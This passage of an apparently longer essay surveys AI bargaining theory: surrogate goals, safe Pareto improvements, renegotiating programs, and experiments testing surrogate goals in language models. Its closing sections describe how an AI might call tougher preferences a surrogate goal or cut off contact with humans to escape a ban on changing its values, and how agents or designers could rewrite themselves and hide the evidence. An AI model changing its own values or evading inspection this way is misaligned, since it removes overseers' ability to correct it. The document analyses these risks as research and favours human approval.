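The rule also ignores any weapon that does the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose the fishery could destroy 4 of the factory's profit at no cost to itself. Doing so would reduce both the total and the amount the fishery has to leave the factory by 4, so the fishery could still extract only 7.

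Diffractor found that the ROSE value doesn't resist conditional threats, which do damage only if the victim refuses to cooperate. If the fishery can destroy 4 of the factory's profit only when the factory doesn't filter, the factory's best selfish payoff falls from 5 to 2. The fishery can then extract 10 by going first, and its ROSE value rises from 7 to 8.5. Raising the damage to 400 would gain it nothing more, so the rule at least gives agents no reason to keep making such threats more destructive. In a later comment, Diffractor reported a different candidate that provably avoids the problem but still needed a lot of work.

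When the parties can't pay each other, the ROSE value may allow more than one deal. In the three-outcome example, B qualifies, as do a lottery with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B and the same lottery with C in place of A. Each gives both players at least the 6 they would average under random dictatorship. Diffractor suggests another round of bargaining to choose between such deals.

The ROSE value also takes the players' utility functions as given, so it is better at resisting agents that acquire new weapons than agents that change their preferences. If the factory's agent comes to value poisoning the river at 11 instead of 4, its best selfish payoff is 11, and the rule awards it that amount. The agents still agree to filter the waste, but the fishery now pays the factory 9 instead of 3. By its original preferences, the factory's agent has gained 6 from the change, even though it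 never poisons the river. Calculating the ROSE value from its original preferences would remove this gain, but the fishery's agent would first have to find out what those preferences were.

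## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A bargaining rule that ignores strategic changes to preferences removes the reward for making them, but it needs a reliable record of what each agent originally wanted. Another approach is to accept that agents will keep making threats and tough demands, and try to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. Agents can do this by strategically changing their preferences.

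### A harmless target for threats

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal. This is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent and its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) value, and it is otherwise unimportant to them.

In Baumann's example, Alice cares most about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She rewrites her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the world contains a useless sphere and Alice is still alive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016,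 and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought of a similar one independently.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical surrogate goal. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. The business tells its AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about it spending the money on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival loses $100 without harming the business.

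In the earlier example, a threatener demands 10 and would lose 20 by carrying out the threat, which would do 100 worth of damage. The target's agent now assigns −100 to the threatener burning 20, the same value it assigns to the real damage.

| | Utility to the agent | Payoff to its principal | Payoff to the threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in** | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| **Agent refuses and the threatener does the damage** | −100 | −100 | −20 |
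| **Agent refuses and the threatener burns 20** | −100 | 0 | −20 |

Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time, and the threatener always follows through after a refusal. The threatener then averages 4 from either threat. The principal loses 28 on average from the ordinary threat (8 in payments and 20 in damage), but only 8 from the surrogate threat. A surrogate goal therefore removes the damage from threats that fail, but it doesn't stop extortion.

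An agent guided by its original preferences should refuse every surrogate threat, because burning money does not harm its principal. But a threatener who expected this would go back to threatening real damage. So the agent has to give in to surrogate threats as often as it would have given in to ordinary ones, which requires actually changing its preferences or binding itself to a policy. Baumann notes that an agent following updateless decision theory could simply adopt the policy.

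### Why the threatener must believe it and not lose by it

A threatener targets what it believes the agent cares about. If it thinks the surrogate goal is fake, it will threaten the original goal. The agent still has that goal and responds as before, so it is no worse off, Baumann argues, than if it had never adopted the surrogate goal.

Once an agent cares about the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide that goal, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks the agent can more easily announce the change before making it. Developers could also build the surrogate goal into an AI system from the start, and a threatener might check for it by running a faithful simulation of the system.

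Adopting a surrogate goal shouldn't leave the threatener worse off, or the threatener will have a reason to oppose it. Baumann points out that threateners might punish agents for adopting preferences that make threats less profitable. They would aim this punishment at the original goal, because that is what the agent cares about when it decides whether to change. The change shouldn't make threats more profitable either, because that would encourage extortion. Baumann suggests adopting a neutral surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, such as a commitment never to give in, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate.

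If the surrogate threat cost 30 to carry out instead of 20, the threatener would gain only 2 from it on average and would prefer the ordinary threat. Burning money avoids this problem because the threatener can burn exactly what the ordinary threat would have cost, whereas the cost of a platinum sphere would vary with the price of platinum and from one threatener to another.

Equal costs still leave the threatener indifferent between the two threats. The agent could break the tie by giving in to ordinary threats slightly less often, say 79% of the time, which would cut the threatener's average from 4 to 3.7. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, the agent's greater resistance would cause the principal more real damage.

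The surrogate goal also must not interfere with the agent's other decisions. A goal about very rare objects seldom matters in ordinary life. Baumann's more elegant option is a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, but the agent would then need to tell threats from ordinary trade. The surrogate goal also shouldn't overlap with the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals. It helps if the surrogate harm has no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants to increase the pressure can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

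Surrogate goals may also fail to deflect threats when several agents choose different ones. If Alice's relatives each choose a different surrogate goal, a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, while a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. Bob might then prefer the death threat.

Yudkowsky objects that the changed agent wouldn't want to stay as it is. It now cares about spheres, so it has the same reason as before to protect what it cares about, either by adding a second surrogate goal or by deleting the first. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new utility function, but admits it isn't clear how to do this without blocking useful changes. A commenter on the post suggests choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway. The changed agent then wouldn't want to delete the goal, because without it the agent would stop preventing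 the cases that happen naturally.

### Improvements that don't depend on predicting the outcome

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their strategies would otherwise have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed the theory for players who send representatives. By default, each player tells its representative to play a game G as well as possible. Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives would reach, which the players may be unable to predict even roughly. The players can instead tell their representatives to play another game, G′, with fewer actions and different utilities. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

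uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G))

for every player i with certainty, where uᵢ is the player's original utility function.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a commission, which can demand the desert or leave it to the other country, and can send an army or only the country's leader. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both commissions send one. The parliaments could agree on new instructions, under which the commissions send only leaders but treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war.

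| | Payoffs with armies | Utilities the commissions use with leaders | True payoffs with leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only country 1 demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only country 2 demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer causes a war. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. With armies, they would go to war one time in 16 and each country's average payoff would be 0.75, compared with 1 with leaders. But the parliaments don't need to know these probabilities, because the new instructions are at least as good for both countries in every row.

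This argument makes two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action (one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does), and removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. This lets the parliaments ignore the option of sending only a leader in the original game. Second, representatives play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent if one can be turned into the other by relabelling the actions, multiplying each player's utilities by a positive constant and adding a constant.

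Both assumptions are fairly weak, but they can fail. Schelling showed that labels and context can help people coordinate, so changing them may change what people do. The first assumption also becomes doubtful if the representatives can make further commitments. If the commissions know that a clash is harmless, they may demand more than they otherwise would.

The instructions also have to be conditional. If country 1 sent only a leader regardless of what country 2 did, country 2 could send its army and take the desert. In a program game, each country can submit a program that plays the new game if the other program has the same form, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can produce any safe Pareto improvement if the default gives each player at least its min–max payoff.

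Sometimes one player can make the change alone, as with a surrogate goal. In another example, two robots share a resource and each chooses between two projects. Robot 1 would steal the resource if it could, so robot 2 guards it closely, which slows them both. Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal and have it value each pair of projects as if the stealing and guarding still happened. Robot 1 then chooses between projects as before, robot 2 stops guarding, and both players gain at least 1 unit of payoff whichever pair of projects the robots choose.

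If only one player can commit, it might prefer to commit to its favourite outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that other players may resist this out of fairness or to protect a reputation for resisting coercion. Those players have less reason to resist a change that also benefits them.

Deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement under these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for all large games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play.

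### Agreements that others can check afterwards

Each commission has to act on utilities that its own country doesn't share, and each country has to trust that the other's commission is doing so. This may be hard to verify, especially if the representatives are neural networks. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for agreements whose violation others can detect from the players' actions. For example, players might promise not to use certain actions. They might also play a token game, in which they secretly write down moves, reveal them together, and then do whatever they had agreed that combination would mean. The players keep their own preferences, and nobody has to inspect their reasoning.

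*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to token games. In its version of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better for player 2, but conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the players could share.

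| | Original game | Token game with payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game, so the two games are equivalent and no outcome leaves either player worse off. If only player 1's token is "dare", player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 gives player 2 3 of the 8. If both tokens are "dare", the players hold a lottery that still has a 5/12 chance of a crash. They can't agree to rule out crashes, because they keep their own preferences and would find daring more attractive. In the desert example, the commissions could avoid war altogether because they had instructions to treat a harmless clash as a war.

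An outsider can help the players avoid the crash. Suppose conceding isn't possible, so the total payoff is −18 for a crash and 6 for every other outcome. The players agree never to crash in the real game. If both tokens are "dare", they pay an outsider 24, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have. They sell the right to this payment in advance. If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players split the price. This works only if the sale doesn't affect how they play, so they might keep the price hidden until afterwards.

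To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine actions per player.

| What the players can change | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Games in which both players could gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Representatives' utility functions** | 6% | 6% |
| **Token games** | 9% | 8% |
| **Token games with money burning** | 11% | 8% |
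| **Token games with payments** | 46% | 13% |

Real negotiations don't have random payoffs, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often improvements will exist. Changing utility functions, the method closest to self-modification, was available least often, but it also led to the fewest disputes. The players would have had to bargain over which improvement to use in 0.2% of all games, compared with 8% for token games with payments.

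### Programs that renegotiate

Choosing between several improvements can bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, using programs that renegotiate when their first choices would lead to a bad outcome. Each program contains a default program and a proposed improvement for each inefficient outcome. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
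2. It works out what would happen if both sides ran their default programs against each other.
3. If both sides propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it takes its default action.

For example, suppose two AI assistants have to choose a meeting time. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Assistants that each insist on their principal's favourite slot could renegotiate to slot 3.

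In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, each player chooses the program that looks best given its beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the players need not reach a Nash equilibrium, and their programs may make incompatible demands. The players must believe, however, that nobody will punish renegotiation, meaning that if two programs fail to agree on an improvement, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's default program. Adding renegotiation then never lowers a player's expected payoff and may raise it. The no-punishment assumption would fail against an opponent that demands more from anyone willing to renegotiate.

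Each program can list every deal it would accept, so that the two don't have to propose exactly the same improvement. The list can depend on the other program. If the two lists overlap, a shared rule picks a deal from the overlap such that no other deal there is better for both sides. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the players are willing to use lists that guarantee each of them at least its payoff in the efficient deal it likes least.

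In the demand game, the efficient deals are 50–50, 60–40 and 40–60, so each side is guaranteed 40. Suppose both programs demand High by default, which would leave both with nothing. Each program adds to its list every deal that gives the other side exactly 40 and itself at least 40. The only deal both add is 40–40, which the players could reach by throwing away $20 or holding a lottery.

Row can safely add these deals because none gives Column more than the 40 it would get from Row's favourite deal, the 60–40 split. Column therefore has no reason to stop accepting that split. If Row also offered deals worth 45 to Column, Column might hold out for one of those. Row's list must also depend on Column's program, because if Row offered 40–40 to every program, the shared rule could pick it when Row would otherwise have got more.

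The main assumption is that the other side won't respond to these additions by withdrawing deals it would have accepted. Players must also prefer longer lists when the extra deals don't change their expected payoffs. Adding deals that are better for everyone must not make the shared rule's result worse for anyone. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the payoffs and that each program can recognise how the other works.

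The guarantee is most valuable when the least favourable efficient deal is still fairly good. In the 60–40 game with blind commitments, the agents clash 4% of the time, and getting 40 each from a clash raises their averages from 48 to 49.6. In the 90–10 game, they clash 64% of the time but are guaranteed only 10 each. Their averages rise from 18 to 24.4, still less than half of what they would get from an even split. (Both figures assume that the agents demand High as often as before.)

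Under the same assumptions, no higher payoff is guaranteed, even if the programs renegotiate many times and must make progress in every round. Suppose each side in the 60–40 game believes that the other will eventually accept a deal that gives it almost 60. Each then concedes as little as possible in every round while waiting for the other to give way. Both could end up with barely more than 40, although they could have had 50 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of bargaining problems, some beliefs can keep the final payoffs arbitrarily close to the guaranteed minimum.

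Renegotiation also requires a deal that both agents prefer to a clash. If two agents have rewritten themselves to prefer no deal to any share below $80, neither regards $40 or even $50 as an improvement. An agent could avoid this by using its tougher preferences only in its default program and judging improvements by its original preferences.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could apply a surrogate goal consistently. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 threat scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat,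 such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The models only had to choose whether to give in to a threat. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in. A successful method would make a model give in to surrogate threats exactly as often as the original model gave in to ordinary ones.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on 69 of the scenarios, and tested it on the other 32. In the version that worked best, they trained it to answer each surrogate threat with its own earlier response to the matching ordinary threat.

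A third method split the task into three prompts. The model first decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten text without seeing the original, so it couldn't reason that burning money would harm nobody. The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model for the rewriting step.

A surrogate goal shouldn't affect how a model behaves when nobody is making a threat. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats in which the model could stop money from burning, for example in a bush fire. The percentages in the table are rough estimates of how much the model's probability of acting changed.

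| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt, answering directly** | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10% |
| **Simple prompt, reasoning first** | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly more than 5% |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9% |
| **Three steps** | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

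Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them considerably. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4 showed no such drop. The other two methods had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers favour the three-step method. Its main failure was with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

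The three-step method may also help in bargaining because the instructions that link its steps are short and readable, so another party could inspect them more easily than a fine-tuned network. That party would still have to verify that the agent runs them and that the model detects and rewrites threats reliably.

The models in this experiment are old, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. Newer models would probably follow the instructions more accurately. The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour to make the test possible. Some models never gave in to any threat, so they trivially treated surrogate and ordinary threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore added instructions explaining which threats to take seriously.

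Real threats also allow more than two responses. A business might answer an attack campaign with advertisements of its own, but the equivalent response to burning money isn't obvious. The threats in the experiment were also fixed texts, so no opponent adapted to the models or had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which goal to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat, which would show more directly whether threateners had a reason to switch to the surrogate goal.

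## Whether cheaper conflict encourages tougher demands

A safe Pareto improvement leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies the agents use. But its existence may change which strategies they use. If an agent or its designer learns in advance that failed bargaining will do less harm, it has a reason to bargain more aggressively. Economists call this moral hazard, as when someone takes more risks because they have insurance.

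The effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit. In the demand game, renegotiating to 40 each after a clash raised the averages of two agents that commit blindly from 48 to 49.6, provided they demanded High no more often than before. But suppose each knows in advance that it will get f after a clash. It is then indifferent between its two demands when

60(1 − q) + fq = 50(1 − q) + 40q

where q is the probability that the other agent demands High. This gives q = 10/(50 − f), so both agents demand High more often as f rises.

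| What each agent gets after a clash | Chance that each demands High | Chance of a clash | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| **20** | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| **30** | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| **40** | 100% | 100% | 40 |

In this equilibrium, both agents end up worse off as clashes become less harmful. The desert example turns out better because a clash between leaders gives each country the same payoff as when neither demands the desert. If both commissions knew this and always demanded the desert, each country would get 1, more than the 0.75 it averaged with armies. But if only country 1 always demanded the desert and country 2 kept demanding it a quarter of the time, country 1 would average 1.75 and country 2 only 0.25.

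### The caravan and the bandits

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) cites Vojta Kovařík for this objection. In Kovařík's example, bandits ambush a caravan carrying goods worth $10, and each side spends $1 on food. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest, so each ends up with $3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides. By default, the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in.

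Now suppose the bandits can leave their weapons at home if the caravan treats them as though they were armed. Giving in no longer damages any goods, and resisting no longer hurts anyone. The caravan's payoff is listed first.

| | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Both sides do better in the right-hand column whatever the caravan does, so this is a safe Pareto improvement if the caravan's behaviour stays the same. But the merchant who sends the caravan can change its instructions. Suppose the merchant and the bandit leader choose their instructions without seeing each other's choice. The bandits do better unarmed whether the caravan resists (−1 instead of −2) or not (4 instead of 3). The merchant expects this and tells the caravan to resist, which gets the merchant 9 instead of 4. This is the only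 equilibrium, and it leaves the bandits with −1, down from 3.

The result is reversed if the bandits can visibly commit first. They get 3 if the caravan sees weapons and gives in, but −1 if it sees none and resists, so they keep their weapons and both sides miss the chance to get 4. Even partial visibility can have the same effect. Suppose the caravan plans to give in but resists if it learns in time that the bandits are unarmed, which happens with probability v. Going unarmed then brings the bandits an average of 4 − 5v, which is less than 3 if v is above 20%.

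Caravans can become tougher without anyone planning it. Suppose many merchants and bandit groups meet at random, and the more profitable behaviour spreads. Unarmed bandits do better than armed ones, so they become more common. Once more than half of bandits are unarmed, caravans that resist do better than those that give in. A merchant might keep hiring the caravan leaders who bring back the most goods, and a company might pick the more aggressive of two AI agents because it gets better results, without knowing why. An agent could also rewrite itself deliberately and remove the evidence.

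Repeated meetings may limit this. A merchant who resists unarmed bandits gains 5 once, but loses 1 on every later trip if the bandits go back to carrying weapons. With more than five later trips, giving in is better, as long as the merchant believes the bandits would go back to weapons and keep carrying them.

The outcome also depends on what else the two sides could do. Suppose the bandits can become farmers, which is worth 1 to them, and the merchant can abandon the route, which is worth 0. Cheaper conflict then ends the robbery, because the bandits expect resistance from the caravan and choose farming instead. The caravan keeps its 9.

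The result is much worse if the people demanding a share are rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If they leave, the merchant gets −1 instead of 9 from sending a caravan through. The rangers expect the merchant to refuse to pay them, so they leave, and the merchant abandons the route. The merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1. Each would have got 3 if nobody had known about the cheaper form of conflict.

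### Two conditions on demands

DiGiovanni expects agents to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and suggests two ways to make this precise. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't joined. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart wouldn't join.

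An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected the counterpart to stay out. Similarly, the merchant's caravan satisfies participation independence because it resists all bandits, armed or unarmed. It violates foreknowledge independence because the merchant, expecting armed bandits, would have told it to give in. Agents that commit blindly in the demand game also satisfy participation independence, since neither can react to whether the other takes part, but they still get tougher as clashes become less damaging.

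Participation independence therefore doesn't answer Kovařík's objection. It only ensures that a counterpart does no worse by joining than by refusing. That is true of the bandits, who get −1 from a resisting caravan if unarmed and −2 if armed. Foreknowledge independence would answer the objection, because the caravan would still give in and both sides would get 4.

DiGiovanni is less sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary, but gives one argument for it. Some counterparts will never take part, and an agent that satisfies the condition treats them as it always would have. The merchant's caravan treats them differently, so if it meets bandits who have kept their weapons, both sides get −2 instead of 3.

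Baumann's idea of threatener-neutrality partly inspired foreknowledge independence. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls a change threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. Foreknowledge independence concerns the target's behaviour rather than the threatener's payoff. A caravan that always gives in satisfies it, but is threatener-friendly because unarmed bandits get 4 instead of 3.

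Suppose the caravan instead gives in to armed bandits but resists unarmed ones 20% of the time. The bandits now average 3 either way, so the policy is threatener-neutral, and the caravan averages 5. The caravan has become tougher, which violates foreknowledge independence, but the bandits have no reason to object. Neutrality is a better guide than foreknowledge independence to whether a threatener will cooperate. However, the caravan has to know the bandits' payoffs to work out the 20%, whereas to satisfy foreknowledge independence it only has to keep behaving as it would have.

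### Adopting the surrogate goal first

Making commitments in the right order is one way to satisfy foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's advice to adopt surrogate goals first and "only then decide whether to make other commitments". An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has no reason to take them less seriously. But a principal who sets the agent's policy first, knowing that the threatener will only burn its own money, loses nothing by telling the agent to refuse every time.

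This order can also solve the bandits' problem. The merchant first gives the caravan a visible surrogate goal that makes it value resisting unarmed bandits at −2, the same as fighting armed ones. The bandits then decide whether to bring weapons, and the caravan sees their choice and responds. The caravan now prefers to give in whether or not they are armed, so the bandits come unarmed and both sides get 4. Without the surrogate goal, the bandits would bring weapons and both sides would get 3. The merchant gains by making the caravan easier to bargain with, whereas the $80 agent made itself harder to bargain with.

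A surrogate goal affects only the decisions an agent makes after adopting it. Oesterheld notes that someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might make other decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train their AI systems. This is less of a problem if an agent changes itself immediately, because its new preferences then guide all its later decisions.

It is also less of a problem in a one-off negotiation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two parties each hire a lawyer to negotiate, under a contract that pays the lawyer as though a harmless clash were a harmful one. A party might beg its lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by complying. The party could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, although it may not know how aggressive different lawyers are.

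Agents can also avoid the problem by reducing the loss from conflict and the gain from winning in the same proportion. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game for Chicken does this. In the original game, a player who dares instead of swerving loses 10 if the other dares and gains 2 if the other swerves. In the token game, the loss is 5 and the gain is 1. Because the ratio is the same, a player who knows about the token game in advance has no more reason to dare than before. The drawback is that conflict must still do some harm. Smaller stakes might also affect decisions outside the game, such as how much to spend on preparing for it.

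### What the other side can verify

A counterpart can in principle check participation independence by reading an agent's program. The counterpart needs to know what the program would have done against an opponent that didn't take part, and a renegotiating program runs the same default program whether or not the opponent takes part. As with other conditional commitments, this may be hard to verify in complex agents.

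Even perfect inspection of the code can't establish foreknowledge independence. Two merchants could send caravans with identical instructions to resist, one because he has always given those instructions and the other because he heard that bandits were giving up their weapons. Only the second merchant violates the condition. To tell the two apart, a counterpart would need evidence of how each merchant chose his instructions, including what he expected at the time. A designer can evade the condition by toughening an agent before anyone inspects it.

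DiGiovanni asks whether an agent could avoid these checks by giving its AI a surrogate goal and letting it do all the bargaining. Counterparts might then only have to verify the change of goal. But the agent's principal could add a dislike of conceding at the same time. An inspector would see both preferences but wouldn't know whether the dislike was there before. Bargaining based on original preferences has the same weakness, because it depends on a reliable record of what those preferences were.

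The three-step method of Oesterheld and colleagues prevents a language model from using the knowledge that a threat is harmless as a reason to refuse it. However, the developer knows that the threat is harmless, and could rewrite the model's instructions so that it gives in less often to threats of every kind. This change would satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. A dated copy of the old instructions would help an inspector detect the change, but it would not help if the developer had planned from the beginning to use a surrogate goal.

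Agents might also violate participation independence by reacting to crude signals. DiGiovanni notes that an agent may avoid looking closely at its counterpart's program because it fears the counterpart could exploit what the agent learns. The agent may instead check only whether the counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more if it does. A counterpart that expects this has a reason not to use them.

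DiGiovanni also thinks that one of the algorithms in the co-authored paper needs reworking. The algorithm offers a fallback deal to any counterpart that uses a similar method of renegotiation, even one that has become more aggressive. In the demand game, this fallback is worth 40, the same as yielding to a High demand, so the counterpart risks nothing by demanding High. Offering the fallback only to counterparts that haven't become more aggressive seems to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm this formally.

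### Private information

Threatener-neutrality is hard to achieve if only the threatener knows how much each threat would cost it. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener that privately learns the cost of carrying out a threat against the original goal and one against the surrogate goal, then makes the cheaper threat. The target can attract more threats to the surrogate goal by choosing a surrogate that is cheaper to threaten on average, but this strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. If the two sides settle by Nash's rule and the threat is fully credible, each dollar off the threatener's cost raises the settlement by 50 cents.

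Suppose the two costs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $10. Baumann's formulas then give the following results.

| Average discount on the surrogate threat | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Average increase in the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **$0** | 50% | $2.82 |
| **$10** | 76% | $6.00 |
| **$20** | 92% | $10.25 |
| **$30** | 98% | $15.04 |

Even without a discount, the target loses more on average, because the threatener can now choose between two threats. The target can't make this loss very small while still deflecting nearly every threat. If the damage from an ordinary threat is large enough, the loss is worth accepting. Choosing a surrogate goal whose costs rise and fall with those of the original goal would reduce the loss. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a tiny discount would be enough if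 both sides knew all the costs.

DiGiovanni suggests a similar concession, in which the target treats a surrogate threat like an ordinary threat that costs α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.1, the target would give in to a surrogate threat costing 20 as often as to an ordinary threat costing 22. This could compensate a threatener who doubts that the surrogate goal is real.

The threatener may well doubt that Alice's surrogate goal is real. Baumann notes that observers often infer an agent's values from its behaviour. They see Alice avoid danger every day, but they never see her spend anything on preventing platinum spheres, because a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect her ordinary decisions. She could make the goal more believable by wasting some resources on it or by letting others inspect her code.

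Private information also makes strategic toughening easier to hide. An agent that starts refusing more offers may have learned that conflict would harm it less than it thought, or it may be exploiting a surrogate goal. Others can't easily tell which if they can't observe how much conflict would harm it. In repeated negotiations, an agent might even turn down an improvement that would benefit it, hoping others will conclude that it needs a better offer.

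### Banning changes of values

Developers could try to remove the problem by forbidding an AI system to change its values. If the ban works, the system can't make itself hate modest deals or enjoy revenge, and it can't become tougher when conflict becomes less damaging. It also can't drift from its original goals through a series of changes that each seem worthwhile at the time, like the paperclip maximiser that ended up working against paperclips. A ban is also simpler to state than a rule that permits only harmless changes.

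But the same ban could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni considers developers who prohibit any change of values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal that could make later conflicts less destructive. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. Baumann objects to an absolute ban more broadly, because there may be other good reasons to change a utility function that nobody has discovered yet.

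The proposed exception would rely on the AI itself to decide whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether it is unable to reach a human, at a time when nobody could correct it. An AI that wanted tougher preferences could describe them as a surrogate goal, or cut off communication so that the exception applied. Even a well-meaning AI might choose a surrogate goal that interfered with its other aims.

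Developers can get much of the benefit without the exception by building a surrogate goal into the system before they deploy it, while people can still test it. They could also train the system to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones, without making it care about them in any other situation. Neither option covers conflicts that nobody foresaw, so an approval process would still be useful for later changes.

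Even if an AI is banned from changing itself, its developers can release a tougher version, and the AI may be able to send a delegate or submit a program that binds it to a tougher policy. If rivals can still change their preferences, a system that can't respond may be easier to exploit. For now, requiring human approval for changes seems safer than letting an AI decide which ones are harmless. But if surrogate goals work only when they are adopted before other bargaining commitments, developers need to consider approving them before the system starts to negotiate.
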